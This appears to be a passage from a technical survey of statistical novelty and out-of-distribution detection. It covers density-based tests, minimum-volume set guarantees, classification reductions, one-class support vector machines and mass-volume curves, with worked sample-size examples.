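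Typicality suggests refusing inputs whose density is too high as well as those whose density is too low. Nalisnick and colleagues turned this into a test for batches of images. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged every batch of ten house-number images while wrongly flagging 1 percent of familiar batches. With only two images per batch, it caught 42 percent, which is a serious limitation for a model that must decide on each input separately. In some cases, such as Glow trained on celebrity faces and tested on CIFAR-10, the densities of familiar and foreign images overlapped almost completely, so the test could not separate them at any batch size.

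In *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Morningstar, Ham and colleagues (2020) aimed to judge images one at a time. Their method computes several summary numbers for each input, including its density, and flags the input when their combination is rare among the training data. They reported better results than other methods that use no labels or examples of outliers. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) also found that a test based on typicality worked well, and argued that the earlier failures do not clearly show that the models had the wrong density.

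Zhang and colleagues think the models had the wrong density. They argue that nobody would expect to draw a house number from the true CIFAR-10 distribution, so house numbers should have zero density under it. A very small error can cause the reversal. Suppose P is spread evenly over a million inputs, and 100 other inputs are outliers. A model that wrongly moves one ten-thousandth of its probability to the outliers gives each of them a higher probability than any familiar input. It would still generate an outlier only once in 10,000 attempts, and its average log-probability on familiar data would fall by only 0.0001. On this view, the typicality tests work because they happen to correct for the model's error.

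Zhang and colleagues concede that they cannot test the assumption of zero density. When the supports overlap, a worse model can detect outliers better. In one experiment, they treated a trained Glow model as the true distribution and trained a second model on its samples. The second model ranked a celebrity face as more suspicious than a familiar image 98 percent of the time, compared with 96 percent for the true density.

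### Density-based detection in 2025 and 2026

Later experiments confirm that a better density model can be a worse detector. When Li and colleagues gradually replaced the fitted covariance of a Gaussian model of image features with the identity matrix, detection steadily improved even as the fit worsened. *OOD Detection with immature Models* (2025) found that partly trained flows detect outliers at least as well as fully trained ones, and mostly better. The problem persists in newer types of model. *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists* (2024) found that diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, assign their highest densities to blurry and unnatural images. Cao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Local Diagnostics of Continuous Normalizing Flow for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found the reversal in flows trained for speech synthesis.

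Researchers have therefore mostly moved away from raw density in pixel space. Gao, He and colleagues (2025) say in *TSRE* that density-based methods generally do worse than classifier-based ones. Their "typical set" is an interval of normal activity for each internal feature of a network, not the set defined above. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) sends each input through a flow and checks whether the result looks like Gaussian noise. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reviews the proposed corrections, including density ratios and typicality, and criticises them all for reducing the model to one or a few numbers.

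Kim and Yoon reversed the ordering by adding noise. Their method uses a separate pretrained network to measure how closely a test image resembles the training images, adds more noise the weaker the resemblance, and then computes the density with a flow. It also worked when they discarded the image and gave the flow only the noise. In that test the flow was responding to the amount of noise, so all the information about familiarity came from the pretrained network.

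Density detects outliers better in feature space than in pixel space. In *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025) applied a diffusion model to the features of pretrained networks and matched the best existing methods. They conclude that the problem is pixel space rather than density itself, which fits Le Lan and Dinh's point that the result depends heavily on the choice of representation.

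The reversal is rare in tables of measurements, such as medical records. *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (2026) tested for it on 47 datasets and found that a simple density test with a normalizing flow was competitive with 13 other methods. The paper attributes the rarity to fewer dimensions and weaker correlations between features, so tables with many strongly correlated features may still show the reversal.

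## Choosing the region from a family of candidate sets

A designer who has chosen a measure of size still has to find the region, and usually knows P only through a training sample. To avoid a region made up only of training points, the designer can fix a family 𝒢 of candidate regions in advance, such as all intervals or all ellipses, and use the sample only to choose among them. Polonik and others studied how such choices behave as the sample grows without limit. Scott and Nowak later gave what were, to their knowledge, the first guarantees for a sample of a given size.

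### The rule and its guarantee

Write P̂(G) for the share of the training sample that falls in G. The designer chooses a mass level α and a tolerance φ, then does the following:

1. Compute P̂(G) for every set G in the family.
2. Keep the sets with P̂(G) ≥ α − φ.
3. Return the one with the smallest size μ(G).

The tolerance has to allow for sampling error in all the sets at once. Let η be the chance of an unrepresentative sample that the designer will accept, say 5 percent. Then φ must be large enough that, with probability at least 1 − η,

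|P(G) − P̂(G)| ≤ φ for every G in 𝒢.

The sample must be accurate about all the candidate sets at once, a property called uniform convergence. Accuracy about each set separately is not enough, because the rule selects small sets that contain many training points, and so tends to pick sets that, by luck, contain more of them than their true probability would predict.

Scott and Nowak's Theorem 3 states that, with probability at least 1 − η, the returned set Ĝ satisfies both

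P(Ĝ) ≥ α − 2φ and μ(Ĝ) ≤ μ_𝒢(α),

where μ_𝒢(α) is the smallest size of any set in the family with true mass at least α.

To prove this, suppose every candidate set's sample mass is within φ of its true mass. A set with true mass at least α then has sample mass at least α − φ, so it passes step 2. The rule returns the smallest set that passes, which is therefore no larger than any candidate with true mass at least α. The returned set has sample mass at least α − φ, so its true mass is at least α − 2φ.

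The argument holds for any distribution P, including one with atoms or no density. But it compares Ĝ only with other sets in the family. If the family contains only single intervals, the rule cannot find the smaller two-piece region for the clusters at −4 and 4.

### How much data the guarantee needs

For a finite family, the tolerance comes from Hoeffding's inequality. The chance that the sample mass of one fixed set is off by more than φ is at most 2e^(−2nφ²), where n is the sample size. With |𝒢| sets, the chance that any of them is off by that much is at most |𝒢| times as large. Setting this equal to η gives

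φ = √[ (ln |𝒢| + ln(2/η)) / 2n ].

Suppose there are 1,000 candidate sets, and the designer wants a tolerance of 0.05 with 95 percent confidence. Solving for n gives ln(40,000)/(2 × 0.05²), or about 2,120 training points. This number grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates, so a million candidates would need about 3,500 points.

Scott and Nowak also state the result as a corollary, in which the chance of failure is at most 2|𝒢|e^(−nε²/2) for a mass shortfall of 2ε. With ε = 0.05, that formula gives a sample size of about 8,480 points. The corollary is correct, but it requires four times as many points as necessary because its exponent is the one for a shortfall of ε. So 8,480 points guarantee a shortfall of at most 0.05, and 2,120 points are enough for 0.1.

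A shortfall of 0.1 is large for a refusal rule. At α = 0.95, it means the model might refuse 15 percent of familiar inputs instead of the 5 percent the designer intended.

#### Infinite families

Most useful families are infinite, but many behave like finite ones on any given sample. The VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, measures this. It is the largest number of points that can be placed so that, for every subset of them, some set in the family contains that subset and none of the other points. An interval can contain neither, either or both of two points on a line. With three points, no interval contains the outer two without the middle one, so intervals have VC dimension 2.

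Balls in d dimensions have VC dimension d + 1, and ellipsoids have d(d+1)/2 + d, which is 5 in the plane and 495 in 30 dimensions. Convex sets in the plane have infinite VC dimension because, however many points we place on a circle, the polygon with any subset of them as its corners leaves out all the others.

A family with VC dimension V can split n points in roughly n^V ways at most, far fewer than the 2^n conceivable ways. The tolerance that Scott and Nowak use is accordingly

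φ = √[ 32 (V ln n + ln(8/η)) / n ],

where V ln n takes the place of ln |𝒢|. The constants are very pessimistic. For intervals, a tolerance of 0.05 at 95 percent confidence would take about 395,000 points. A sharper inequality that applies specifically to distributions on a line, due to Dvoretzky, Kiefer and Wolfowitz, brings this down to about 2,950. The general formula is better evidence about how the requirement grows with V than about how much data to collect.

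A designer can also give different sets different tolerances. If each set has a binary code, and no code is the beginning of another, then the code's length times ln 2 can replace ln |𝒢| in the finite formula, so sets with shorter codes get smaller tolerances. A designer can instead estimate the tolerance from the training data by measuring how well the family's sets can match random plus and minus signs attached to the points.

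#### Moving the error from mass to volume

Under Theorem 3, the returned region is never larger than the best candidate, but it may hold too little of P's mass. Scott and Nowak therefore add a factor ν between −1 and 1 and require P̂(G) ≥ α − νφ. Setting ν = 1 gives the original rule, and ν = 0 gives Polonik's estimator.

With 1,000 candidates and about 53,000 training points, φ is 0.01. At α = 0.95 the choices are then:

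| ν | Sample mass required | True mass guaranteed | Size at most that of the best candidate with mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94% | 93% | 95% |
| 0 | 95% | 94% | 96% |
| −1 | 96% | 95% | 97% |

A designer who has promised to refuse at most 5 percent of familiar inputs needs the rule in the last row. This rule produces a larger region and requires enough data to keep α + 2φ below 1. With 2,120 points and φ = 0.05, the region would have to cover the entire sample, and the guarantee would set no limit on its size. Conformal methods can control the mass with less enlargement by adjusting the region on held-out data.

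### Letting the family grow

No fixed family suits every distribution P. A small family may contain nothing close to the true minimum-volume set, while one rich enough to approximate every region has infinite VC dimension. Scott and Nowak resolve this by enlarging the family as the sample grows. They prove that, for every P, the missing mass and the excess volume both converge to zero with probability 1 if the tolerance still shrinks to zero and the best candidate's volume approaches the true minimum. This property is called universal consistency.

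A simple example is a histogram that divides the unit cube into cells, with k along each side. The candidates are all possible unions of cells. The k^d cells give 2^(k^d) candidates, and the tolerance goes to zero if k^d grows more slowly than n. With ten cells per side, a tolerance of 0.05 takes about 14,600 points in two dimensions and 1.4 trillion in ten. Universal consistency only guarantees behavior as n goes to infinity, so in high dimensions it may guarantee nothing about the results from any sample a laboratory could collect.

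A region can also reach the right mass and size without being in the right place. On a uniform distribution, for example, many different regions have the same mass and size. If μ is a probability distribution and the set of inputs whose density equals the threshold has zero volume, the region converges to the true minimum-volume set, meaning that the volume on which the two disagree goes to zero.

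#### Choosing the complexity automatically

The designer still has to decide how fast to refine the histogram. Structural risk minimisation, a method from classification, makes this choice by charging each set for its complexity. In Scott and Nowak's version, the rule returns the set that minimises

μ(G) + 2φ(G), subject to P̂(G) ≥ α − φ(G),

where the tolerance φ(G) is larger for sets from finer partitions.

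Their guarantee compares the result with the choice of someone who knew P. Add the excess volume and the missing mass to get a total error. With probability at least 1 − η, this error is at most (1 + 1/γ) times the smallest value of

μ(G) − μ* + 2φ(G)

among candidates with true mass at least α. Here μ* is the size of the true minimum-volume set and γ is the density at its edge. The theorem assumes that P has a density and that minimum-volume sets with exactly the required mass exist. The designer doesn't know γ, but if μ is a probability distribution, 1/γ is at most 1/(1 − α). At α = 0.95 the factor is then at most 21.

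Rescaling μ doesn't change which set is chosen when the mass is fixed, but it can in this version, which adds a volume to a quantity measured in units of probability. If μ is uniform over a box and the designer doubles the box's volume, every candidate's size halves while the complexity penalty stays the same, which favours coarser sets.

#### Trees and their rates

A dyadic decision tree cuts the unit cube in half along one coordinate, then cuts some of the halves in half, and so on. It accepts or refuses each final cell. Unlike a regular histogram, it can use large cells in the interior of the region and small ones only near the edge.

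Scott and Nowak analyse these trees for distributions with a bounded density and a region whose boundary is not too rough. This means that when a regular grid divides the cube into m^d cells, the boundary crosses at most a constant times m^(d−1) of them, as an ordinary smooth surface does. The expected error then shrinks at least as fast as a constant times (log n / n)^(1/d). No method can achieve a faster rate than n^(−1/d) for this class, so the trees are optimal apart from the logarithm. At the n^(−1/d) rate, halving the error takes 4 times as much data in two dimensions and 1,024 times as much in ten.

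If only d′ of the d features are relevant, the rate improves to (log n / n)^(1/d′) for d′ of at least 2, even if we don't know in advance which features those are. A feature counts as irrelevant only if the density stays constant as the feature varies from 0 to 1. A feature that is bell-shaped noise, unrelated to everything else, therefore still counts as relevant.

#### Experiments in two dimensions

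Scott and Nowak tested the histogram rule on a round Gaussian with standard deviation 0.15 in the middle of the unit square. They set α = 0.8, for which the true region is a disc with an area of about 0.23. They allowed up to 40 cells per side and used nine sample sizes from 100 to 1,000,000, repeating the test 100 times at each size.

The rule is easy to compute exactly in this case. All cells of a given histogram have the same area, so we add cells from the fullest down until the region holds enough of the sample. We then compare the regions from different resolutions.

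The theory's tolerances visibly affect the results. With 10,000 points and 15 cells per side, φ is about 0.09. The rule therefore requires the region to contain 71 percent of the sample at ν = 1, 80 percent at ν = 0 and 89 percent at ν = −1, and the plotted regions grow as ν decreases. Setting ν = 0 gave a lower total error than ν = 1 because it divided the error between mass and volume. The errors plotted for ν = 0 stay below 0.12, while the plot for ν = 1 needs a scale up to 0.5. However, the area of disagreement with the true disc hardly depended on ν.

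The tree experiments used a mixture of two Gaussians with α = 0.9 and samples of 100, 1,000 and 10,000. The tolerance that gives the optimal rate was too large to produce meaningful results until it was multiplied by 0.01. A tolerance based on random signs needed no such adjustment, but the chosen region then included tiny isolated cells around single data points. Increasing the tolerance according to each cell's area removed them. Taking a majority vote over many shifted grids smoothed the region's blocky edges, and with 10,000 points the result looked almost identical to the true region. These were visual judgements of typical runs in two dimensions, so they show that the rule can work but not how it compares with other methods.

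### Turning the problem into classification

Volume is easy to calculate for regions built from histograms or trees, but there is no simple formula for the volume of a region defined by a model such as a neural network. A designer can estimate it by drawing artificial points from μ and counting how many fall inside. A shortcut is to label the training data "real" and these points "artificial", then train an ordinary two-class classifier to tell them apart.

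Steinwart and colleagues worked out when this is justified. Suppose μ is a probability distribution, p is the density of P relative to μ, and the designer wants the region where p exceeds a threshold t. Give the real data a total weight of s = 1/(1 + t) and the artificial data the rest. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a point at x is real is

s p(x) / (s p(x) + 1 − s),

which is above one half exactly when p(x) > t. The best possible classifier therefore accepts exactly the density level set.

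In the blood-test example, let μ be uniform from −10 to 10. The density of P relative to μ is 20 times the ordinary density, so the region from −1.96 to 1.96 corresponds to t = 1.17. The designer should give the real readings 46 percent of the weight and the artificial ones 54 percent.

The classifier's weighted error rate for an accepted region G is

[ P(outside G) + t μ(G) ] / (1 + t),

a combination of the false rejection rate and the volume. Minimising it is the same as maximising excess mass, a connection that Steinwart and colleagues believed nobody had noticed before. It also gives designers something they can measure. The usual yardstick, the volume on which the chosen region and the true one disagree, depends on the unknown true region, and the paper reports no known way to estimate it with guaranteed accuracy. The error rate needs only fresh samples from P and μ, and it approaches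 its minimum exactly when the disagreement goes to zero.

They applied the idea to a support vector machine, a classifier that looks for a boundary with a wide margin between the classes, and proved it universally consistent when there are as many artificial points as real ones. The earlier conference version, *Density Level Detection is Classification* (Steinwart, Hush and Scovel, 2004), also includes learning rates. They warn that the justification covers only artificial points drawn from μ with suitable weights. Researchers had long generated artificial outliers in other ways, some of which may work badly.

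Their experiments compared the method with one-class support vector machines, which use no artificial points, and with fitted Gaussian densities. On two ten-dimensional synthetic problems, the Gaussian methods did best, as expected on nearly Gaussian data, and the new method came next for most thresholds. On 16 months of network traffic from one computer, summarised as 11,664 hourly records of 12 features, the new method and a mixture of Gaussians did about equally well, and both clearly outperformed the one-class machine at nearly all thresholds. The comparison favours methods designed to find small-volume sets under a uniform μ, and Steinwart and colleagues acknowledge that it may put the one-class machine at a disadvantage.

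A designer who wants to fix the mass instead of t can minimise the share of artificial points accepted while still accepting a share α of the real ones. Scott and Nowak proposed this variant and noted that its target doesn't depend on the size of the box the designer draws for μ. El-Yaniv and Nisenson report that Davenport, Baraniuk and Scott tried it in 2006 and obtained significantly smaller regions than a one-class machine at about the same false rejection rate.

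The reduction is still in use. *Bridging Unsupervised and Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection* (2025) trains a ReLU network on normal data, known anomalies, and artificial anomalies drawn uniformly from the input space. If the known anomalies are also uniform, the target is the ordinary density level set. Otherwise, the mixture of known and artificial anomalies in effect becomes the measure of volume.

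### Why uniform artificial points fail in high dimensions

Suppose an instrument has ten channels with independent standard normal readings, and μ is uniform over the box from −10 to 10 in every channel. The smallest region containing 95 percent of the readings is a ball of radius 4.3, which fills about one two-millionth of the box. A designer who draws a million artificial points will probably find none inside the ball. The designer then cannot use the sample to compare the volumes of reasonable regions, and the classifier can separate the two classes perfectly with a boundary almost anywhere in the empty space around the data.

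A tighter box helps, but not once the number of dimensions is large. Tax and Duin (2001), in *Uniform Object Generation for Optimizing One-class Classifiers*, consider data that fill a cube and artificial points drawn from a cube with edges 10 percent longer. The larger cube has 2.6 times the volume in 10 dimensions and 17 times in 30. If the edges are 50 percent longer, the ratio is about 3,300 in 20 dimensions.

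Tax and Duin draw the artificial points from a ball fitted around the data instead, which avoids wasting points in the corners of a box. They used the points to tune a one-class method on handwritten digits compressed from 1,024 dimensions to about 30. Even so, they needed 100,000 artificial points for a reasonably reliable estimate of volume. They also caution that a classifier trained directly on such points must draw a closed boundary around the data and handle artificial points that fall among the real ones and greatly outnumber them.

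#### Sampling only where there are data

El-Yaniv and Nisenson place the artificial points more selectively. For a sample of n inputs, their algorithm works as follows:

1. Lay a grid over the input space, with cells that shrink slowly as n grows.
2. List the cells that contain at least one training input.
3. Draw n artificial points, each from a randomly chosen cell on the list and uniformly within that cell.
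4. Train a classifier that gives each input a score for being real.
5. Set a threshold near the score below which a share δ of the training inputs fall.
6. Refuse every input that lies outside the listed cells or scores below the threshold.

The artificial points have constant density within the listed cells, so the ideal score there rises with p. Rejecting the lowest δ of scores therefore rejects the lowest-density inputs. The algorithm also adds tiny random noise to the scores to break ties where the density is flat. El-Yaniv and Nisenson prove that if the classifier is consistent, the rule converges to low-density rejection or, when P has a δ-jump, to the slightly more cautious rule described earlier.

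Unlike the method of Steinwart and colleagues, their approach needs δ instead of a density threshold and does not need a bounded box. The designer can change δ without retraining, because only the cut-off changes. However, the classifier's score has to order inputs correctly, whereas a level-set classifier only has to get the sign right. The proof therefore covers smooth losses such as the logistic loss, while the support vector machine's hinge loss requires a modified algorithm. The artificial points need not be uniform, as long as their density relative to P is higher where P is sparse.

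The guarantee is again asymptotic, and it is weak for small samples. The algorithm subtracts a safety margin from the budget, and the paper suggests a margin of 1/∛n. With a budget of δ = 0.05, this margin is at least as large as the budget until n exceeds 8,000. The theory also allows margins that shrink faster, nearly as fast as 1/√n.

The model also refuses every familiar input that lands in an empty cell, and such inputs can be common in high dimensions. Suppose a million training inputs are spread evenly over a 30-dimensional cube with sides of length 1. The cell width suggested in the paper is then about 0.65, so each side of the cube crosses at least two cells, and the cube contains parts of more than a billion. At least 98 percent of new familiar inputs would land in empty cells. The problem is less severe for real data, which usually concentrate near far fewer dimensions. El-Yaniv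 and Nisenson suggest widening the cells until few training inputs are alone in their cell, since the share of such inputs indicates how much of P lies in empty cells. They leave the best width as an open question.

### When finding the smallest set is computationally hard

For simple shapes such as ellipsoids, the main obstacle in high dimensions is computation. A sample size that grows like d² is enough, but step 3 of the basic rule requires finding the smallest ellipsoid that contains 95 percent of the points. Finding the smallest ball or ellipsoid around all the points is tractable. Leaving some out is much harder, because there are about 10^85 ways to choose which 50 of 1,000 points to exclude.

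Gao, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Computing High-dimensional Confidence Sets for Arbitrary Distributions*, study how close an efficient algorithm can come without assumptions about P. Their benchmark is the smallest ball that holds slightly more than the required mass. A crude method tries balls centred on training points. One of these, with twice the radius of the best ball, must cover the best ball, but its volume is 2^d times as large. The best earlier algorithms reduced this factor to roughly exp(d/log d), and the new one achieves exp(d^(1/2+o(1))), where o(1) vanishes as d grows. Ignoring that term and the constants, the factor in 100 dimensions is about 22,000, compared with 10^30 for the crude method. Increasing a ball's radius by about 10 percent in 100 dimensions would multiply its volume by the same 22,000.

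The centre of the best ball is hard to locate because a handful of points on the ball's edge may determine it. The mean of the points inside is easier to estimate, and most of those points are nearly as close to the mean as to the centre, provided that no direction has a very large variance. The algorithm therefore shrinks the directions of large variance, finds a ball around the mean, and then reverses the shrinking, which turns the ball into an ellipsoid.

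The result depends on returning an ellipsoid rather than a ball. Gao and colleagues prove that, for any fixed ε > 0, no efficient algorithm can always return a ball whose radius is within a factor of 1 + d^(−ε) of the best, unless P = NP. This rules out a volume factor of about exp(d^(1−ε)), which is far worse than the ellipsoid's factor when ε is small.

The proof encodes a network as a set of points, one for each node, with linked nodes slightly closer together than unlinked ones. A ball of a certain radius can contain k of the points only if the network has k nodes that are all linked to one another, and finding such a group is a standard NP-hard problem. Adding coordinates that are always zero makes the dimension as large as the theorem requires. Data from an instrument are unlikely to look like this. When the points in the best ball vary about equally in all directions, the algorithm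 does much better and can return an actual ball whose volume is within a constant factor of the best.

Under the small set expansion hypothesis, a conjecture in complexity theory, the same limit on the radius applies even if the ball only has to hold a small fixed fraction of the required mass.

Competing with the best ellipsoid is harder still than competing with the best ball. If 95 percent of the points lie on a lower-dimensional subspace, an ellipsoid of zero volume covers them, and it is NP-hard to tell whether such an ellipsoid exists. *Learning Confidence Ellipsoids and Applications to Robust Subspace Recovery* (Gao, Shan and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares its result only with ellipsoids whose longest axis is at most β times the shortest. For any τ between 0 and 1, its algorithm finds an ellipsoid whose volume is within a factor of about β^(2τd) of the best of these, up to constants,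 but the share of points left out can rise from δ to a constant times δ/τ.

A refusal rule loses a lot of coverage in that exchange. With δ = 0.05 and τ = √δ, the share left out is a constant times 22 percent. The paper also shows that, under the small set expansion hypothesis, some dependence on β is unavoidable even when the mass requirement is relaxed slightly. Every convex set is close to some ellipsoid, so the algorithm also finds approximately smallest convex regions, as long as they are not too elongated. Since convex sets have infinite VC dimension, finite VC dimension is sufficient but not necessary for learning a nearly smallest region.

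## Estimating the region through densities, kernels, neighbours and networks

Most novelty-detection software computes a score for each input and accepts those that score above a cut-off, instead of searching over sets. The smallest region with mass α consists of the inputs where P has the highest density, so a score gives the right region if it ranks inputs in the same order as the density does, at least near the region's edge. The methods differ in how they get that ranking from a sample.

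### Cutting off a density estimate

A kernel density estimate puts a small bump, usually a normal curve, on every training input and averages the bumps. For n training inputs in d dimensions,

p̂(x) = (1/(n h^d)) Σ K((x_i − x)/h),

where K is the shape of the bump and h is its width, called the bandwidth. The plug-in rule accepts x when p̂(x) is at least the density threshold γ.

Rigollet and Vert (2009), in *Optimal rates for plug-in estimators of density level sets*, worked out how fast this region approaches the true one. The rate depends on two properties of the density near γ. The first is its smoothness β, roughly the number of derivatives it has there. The second is a margin exponent, written κ here, defined by the condition that the volume of inputs whose density is within ε of γ, excluding those exactly at γ, is at most a constant times ε^κ. If the density is nearly flat at the region's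 edge, κ is small, and a slight error in p̂ puts many inputs on the wrong side. The standard case is κ = 1, where the density crosses γ at a steady slope.

With a suitable bandwidth, the expected volume on which the estimated and true regions disagree is at most a constant times

(n / log n)^(−κβ/(2β+d)),

and the expected shortfall in excess mass is at most a constant times n^(−(1+κ)β/(2β+d)). Rigollet and Vert also proved that no other estimator can have a faster rate when κβ is at most 1. The table takes β = κ = 1 and ignores the logarithm.

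| Dimensions | Data needed to halve the disagreement | Data needed to halve the excess-mass shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 times as much | 2.8 times |
| 2 | 16 times | 4 times |
| 10 | 4,096 times | 64 times |
| 30 | 4.3 billion times | 65,536 times |

The shortfall shrinks faster because the inputs on the wrong side have densities close to γ, so each mistake adds little to it. The estimate also improves faster when the density is smoother. With β = 2, halving the disagreement in ten dimensions takes 128 times as much data.

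Rigollet and Vert show that where the density is far from the threshold γ, the plug-in rule's estimate only has to be good enough to tell whether the density at an input is above or below γ. The density can be very rough there without affecting the rate. This weakens the common objection that the rule estimates the whole density when the designer needs only one level set.

Plateaus cause more trouble. If the density is 0.5 on the interval from 0 to 1 and lower elsewhere, and γ is also 0.5, an arbitrarily small error in p̂ can add or remove the whole interval. Rigollet and Vert address this by moving the cut-off slightly above γ to exclude the plateau, or slightly below to include it, by an amount that shrinks as n grows.

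Their theorem takes γ as given. A designer who fixes the mass must also estimate γ, and setting it from the training readings' own estimated densities can fail badly. Suppose an instrument has ten channels with independent standard normal readings, and the designer has 1,000 training readings. A common rule of thumb, h = n^(−1/(d+4)), gives a bandwidth of 0.61. Each training reading sits at the peak of its own bump, so its estimated density is at least one full bump height. A new reading gets only about a tenth of a bump height on average from all 1,000 bumps. If the designer sets the cut-off at the 5th percentile of the training readings' estimated densities, the model refuses more than 90 percent of new readings from the same distribution. The designer can avoid this by leaving out each reading's own bump when estimating its density, or by setting the cut-off on held-out data.

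### One-class support vector machines

Scholkopf, Williamson and colleagues, in *Support Vector Method for Novelty Detection*, proposed a method that doesn't estimate the density. A function Φ maps each input to a point in a high-dimensional feature space, and the method looks for a plane that separates most of these points from the origin, as far from the origin as possible. It solves

minimise ½‖w‖² − ρ + (1/(νn)) Σ ξ_i
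subject to ⟨w, Φ(x_i)⟩ ≥ ρ − ξ_i and ξ_i ≥ 0.

Here w is the plane's direction, ρ is its offset, and ξ_i is the amount by which training input i falls short of the plane. The designer chooses ν, a number between 0 and 1, and a kernel, which gives the inner product of two mapped inputs directly. The usual kernel is the Gaussian, k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖²/2σ²), with bandwidth σ.

The solution accepts x when Σ a_i k(x_i, x) ≥ ρ, where the weights a_i add up to 1 and each lies between 0 and 1/(νn). The sum is a kernel density estimate with weights that can differ between training inputs. At ν = 1 every weight must equal 1/n, which gives an ordinary kernel density estimate. When ν is small, most weights are usually zero. The model needs to store only the training inputs with positive weight, called support vectors, so it is faster to use.

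Every training input strictly outside the region has the maximum weight, 1/(νn), and the weights add up to 1, so at most a share ν of the training inputs can be outside. Because no weight can exceed this maximum, at least a share ν must be support vectors. Scholkopf and colleagues proved that both shares converge to ν as the sample grows, if P has no atoms and the kernel is smooth enough. Setting ν equal to the rejection budget δ therefore seems natural.

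However, this controls only the region's mass. The method keeps the region small in feature space, and as Scholkopf and colleagues point out, the kernel determines what counts as small there. For the two equal clusters at −4 and 4, with ν = 0.05 and a very large σ, the Gaussian kernel is close to 1 − ‖x − x′‖²/2σ², so the score falls steadily with distance from a weighted average of the data. That average is 0 by symmetry, so the machine accepts the equal-tailed interval from about −5.6 to 5.6 instead of the smallest region.

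Support vector data description (Tax and Duin, 2004) is a closely related method that encloses the mapped inputs in a ball. In the notation of Chang, Lee and Lin, except that c is the centre, it minimises R² + C Σ ξ_i subject to ‖Φ(x_i) − c‖² ≤ R² + ξ_i and ξ_i ≥ 0, and it rejects x when ‖Φ(x) − c‖² exceeds R². The constant C plays the role of 1/(νn). With a Gaussian kernel, every mapped input has length 1, so being close to c is the same as having a large inner product with c, and the two methods give the same region. The ball is small in feature space, but its size is again not a direct measure of volume in the input space.

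#### When the method finds the smallest region

Vert and Vert (2006), in *Consistency and Convergence Rates of One-Class SVMs and Related Algorithms*, studied whether the one-class machine converges to a region of minimum volume, which was an open question at the time. They used an equivalent form of the problem, which minimises the average of max(0, 1 − f(x_i)) plus λ times the squared norm of f, and normalised the kernel so that each bump has total volume 1. They kept λ fixed and let σ shrink slowly as n grew.

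In the limit, the problem splits into a separate one at each point. At a point with density p, the best value f minimises p · max(0, 1 − f) + λf², which gives f = p/(2λ) if p ≤ 2λ and f = 1 otherwise. The fitted function therefore converges to the density capped at 2λ and divided by 2λ. Vert and Vert used this to prove that thresholding the function recovers the density level set at any level below 2λ, in the sense that the excess mass converges to its maximum. The theorem assumes that the density and the data are bounded. Their bound on the rate of convergence is always slower than 1/√n and gets worse as the dimension rises.

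The theorem also shows why setting ν to δ is a poor choice. Comparing the total volume under the fitted function with the total under its limit gives

ν = ∫ min(p(x), 2λ) dx,

so ν is the area under the density after everything above 2λ has been cut away. For the standard normal blood test, with its far tails removed to keep the data bounded, ν = 0.05 gives 2λ = 0.008. The limiting function is then flat for all readings within 2.8 of the centre. The smallest region with 95 percent of the mass ends at 1.96, where the density is 0.058, and no cut-off on a flat function can find that edge. To recover it, ν has to be above 0.28, and the designer has to choose a new cut-off instead of using ρ.

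### Comparing scores by mass and volume

The designer still has to choose the bandwidth, usually without examples of outliers. Davenport, Baraniuk and Scott (2006), in *Learning Minimum Volume Sets with Support Vector Machines*, note that many settings of a one-class support vector machine satisfy the mass constraint, so the designer has to estimate the volume of each resulting region and pick the smallest.

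*Mass Volume Curves and Anomaly Ranking* extends this comparison from single regions to whole scores. For each mass level α, a score has a cut-off that accepts a share α of P, and the mass-volume curve plots the volume of the accepted region against α. A lower curve is better. The density has the lowest possible curve, V(α), which is the volume of the smallest region with mass α. Any strictly increasing transformation of the density has the same curve because it leaves the ranking unchanged.

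The table compares three scores on the equal clusters at −4 and 4. The entries are the total length of the accepted region.

| Mass accepted | Density | Closeness to 0 | Closeness to −4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2.1 | 7.5 | 2.6 |
| 80% | 5.1 | 9.7 | 16.5 |
| 95% | 7.8 | 11.3 | 18.6 |
| 99% | 10.3 | 12.7 | 20.1 |

A one-class machine with a very large bandwidth ranks points by their closeness to 0. Ranking by closeness to −4 does better at 40 percent, where one cluster is enough, but much worse once the region must include the other cluster. The curves of two scores can therefore cross, and then neither score is better overall. For a model that may refuse only a few familiar inputs, the better score is the one whose curve is lower at the right-hand end.

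A designer estimates the mass from a sample and the volume from points drawn uniformly in a box around the data. The sample has to be separate from the training data, because otherwise a density estimate with a tiny bandwidth would appear to hold 95 percent of the mass in almost no volume. *Mass Volume Curves and Anomaly Ranking* also gives confidence bands for the curve, computed by repeatedly drawing new samples from a smoothed version of the data.

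Two finished regions may differ in both mass and volume, so Davenport and colleagues score a region G by

(1/(1 − α)) · max(α − P(G), 0) + μ(G),

with lower scores being better. If μ is uniform over a box and α is 0.95, each percentage point of missing mass costs as much as adding a fifth of the box to the region. They suspect that classifiers trained against artificial outliers beat one-class machines on their five datasets partly because the classifiers' error estimates are more accurate. In some cases, the minimum-volume sets did nearly as well as a classifier trained on real anomalies, which suggests that uniform outliers can be a workable assumption.

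But it is still an assumption. Thomas, Feuillard and Gramfort (2015) explain in *Calibration of One-Class SVM for MV set estimation* that minimising the area under the mass-volume curve is the same as maximising the chance that a uniformly distributed outlier is scored as more suspicious than a familiar input. The curve gives no information about other kinds of outliers, and it changes with the coordinates in which the designer measures volume.

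#### Tuning a one-class machine by volume

Thomas and colleagues use the right-hand end of this curve to choose the bandwidth:

1. Put 80 percent of the data in a training set and hold out the rest.
2. For each candidate bandwidth, train a one-class machine with ν = 0.4.
3. For ten mass levels from 91 to 99 percent, find the cut-off that accepts that share of the held-out data.
4. Estimate the volume of each accepted region from 10,000 uniform points.
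5. Choose the bandwidth with the smallest area under this part of the curve, and use its cut-off for the desired mass.

They repeat this over several random splits and average the resulting functions. A machine trained with ν = 0.4 rejects far too many points at its own offset, but the function it learns follows the density closely enough near the edge of the 95 percent region. Changing the cut-off also gives nested regions, whereas retraining with a different ν may not.

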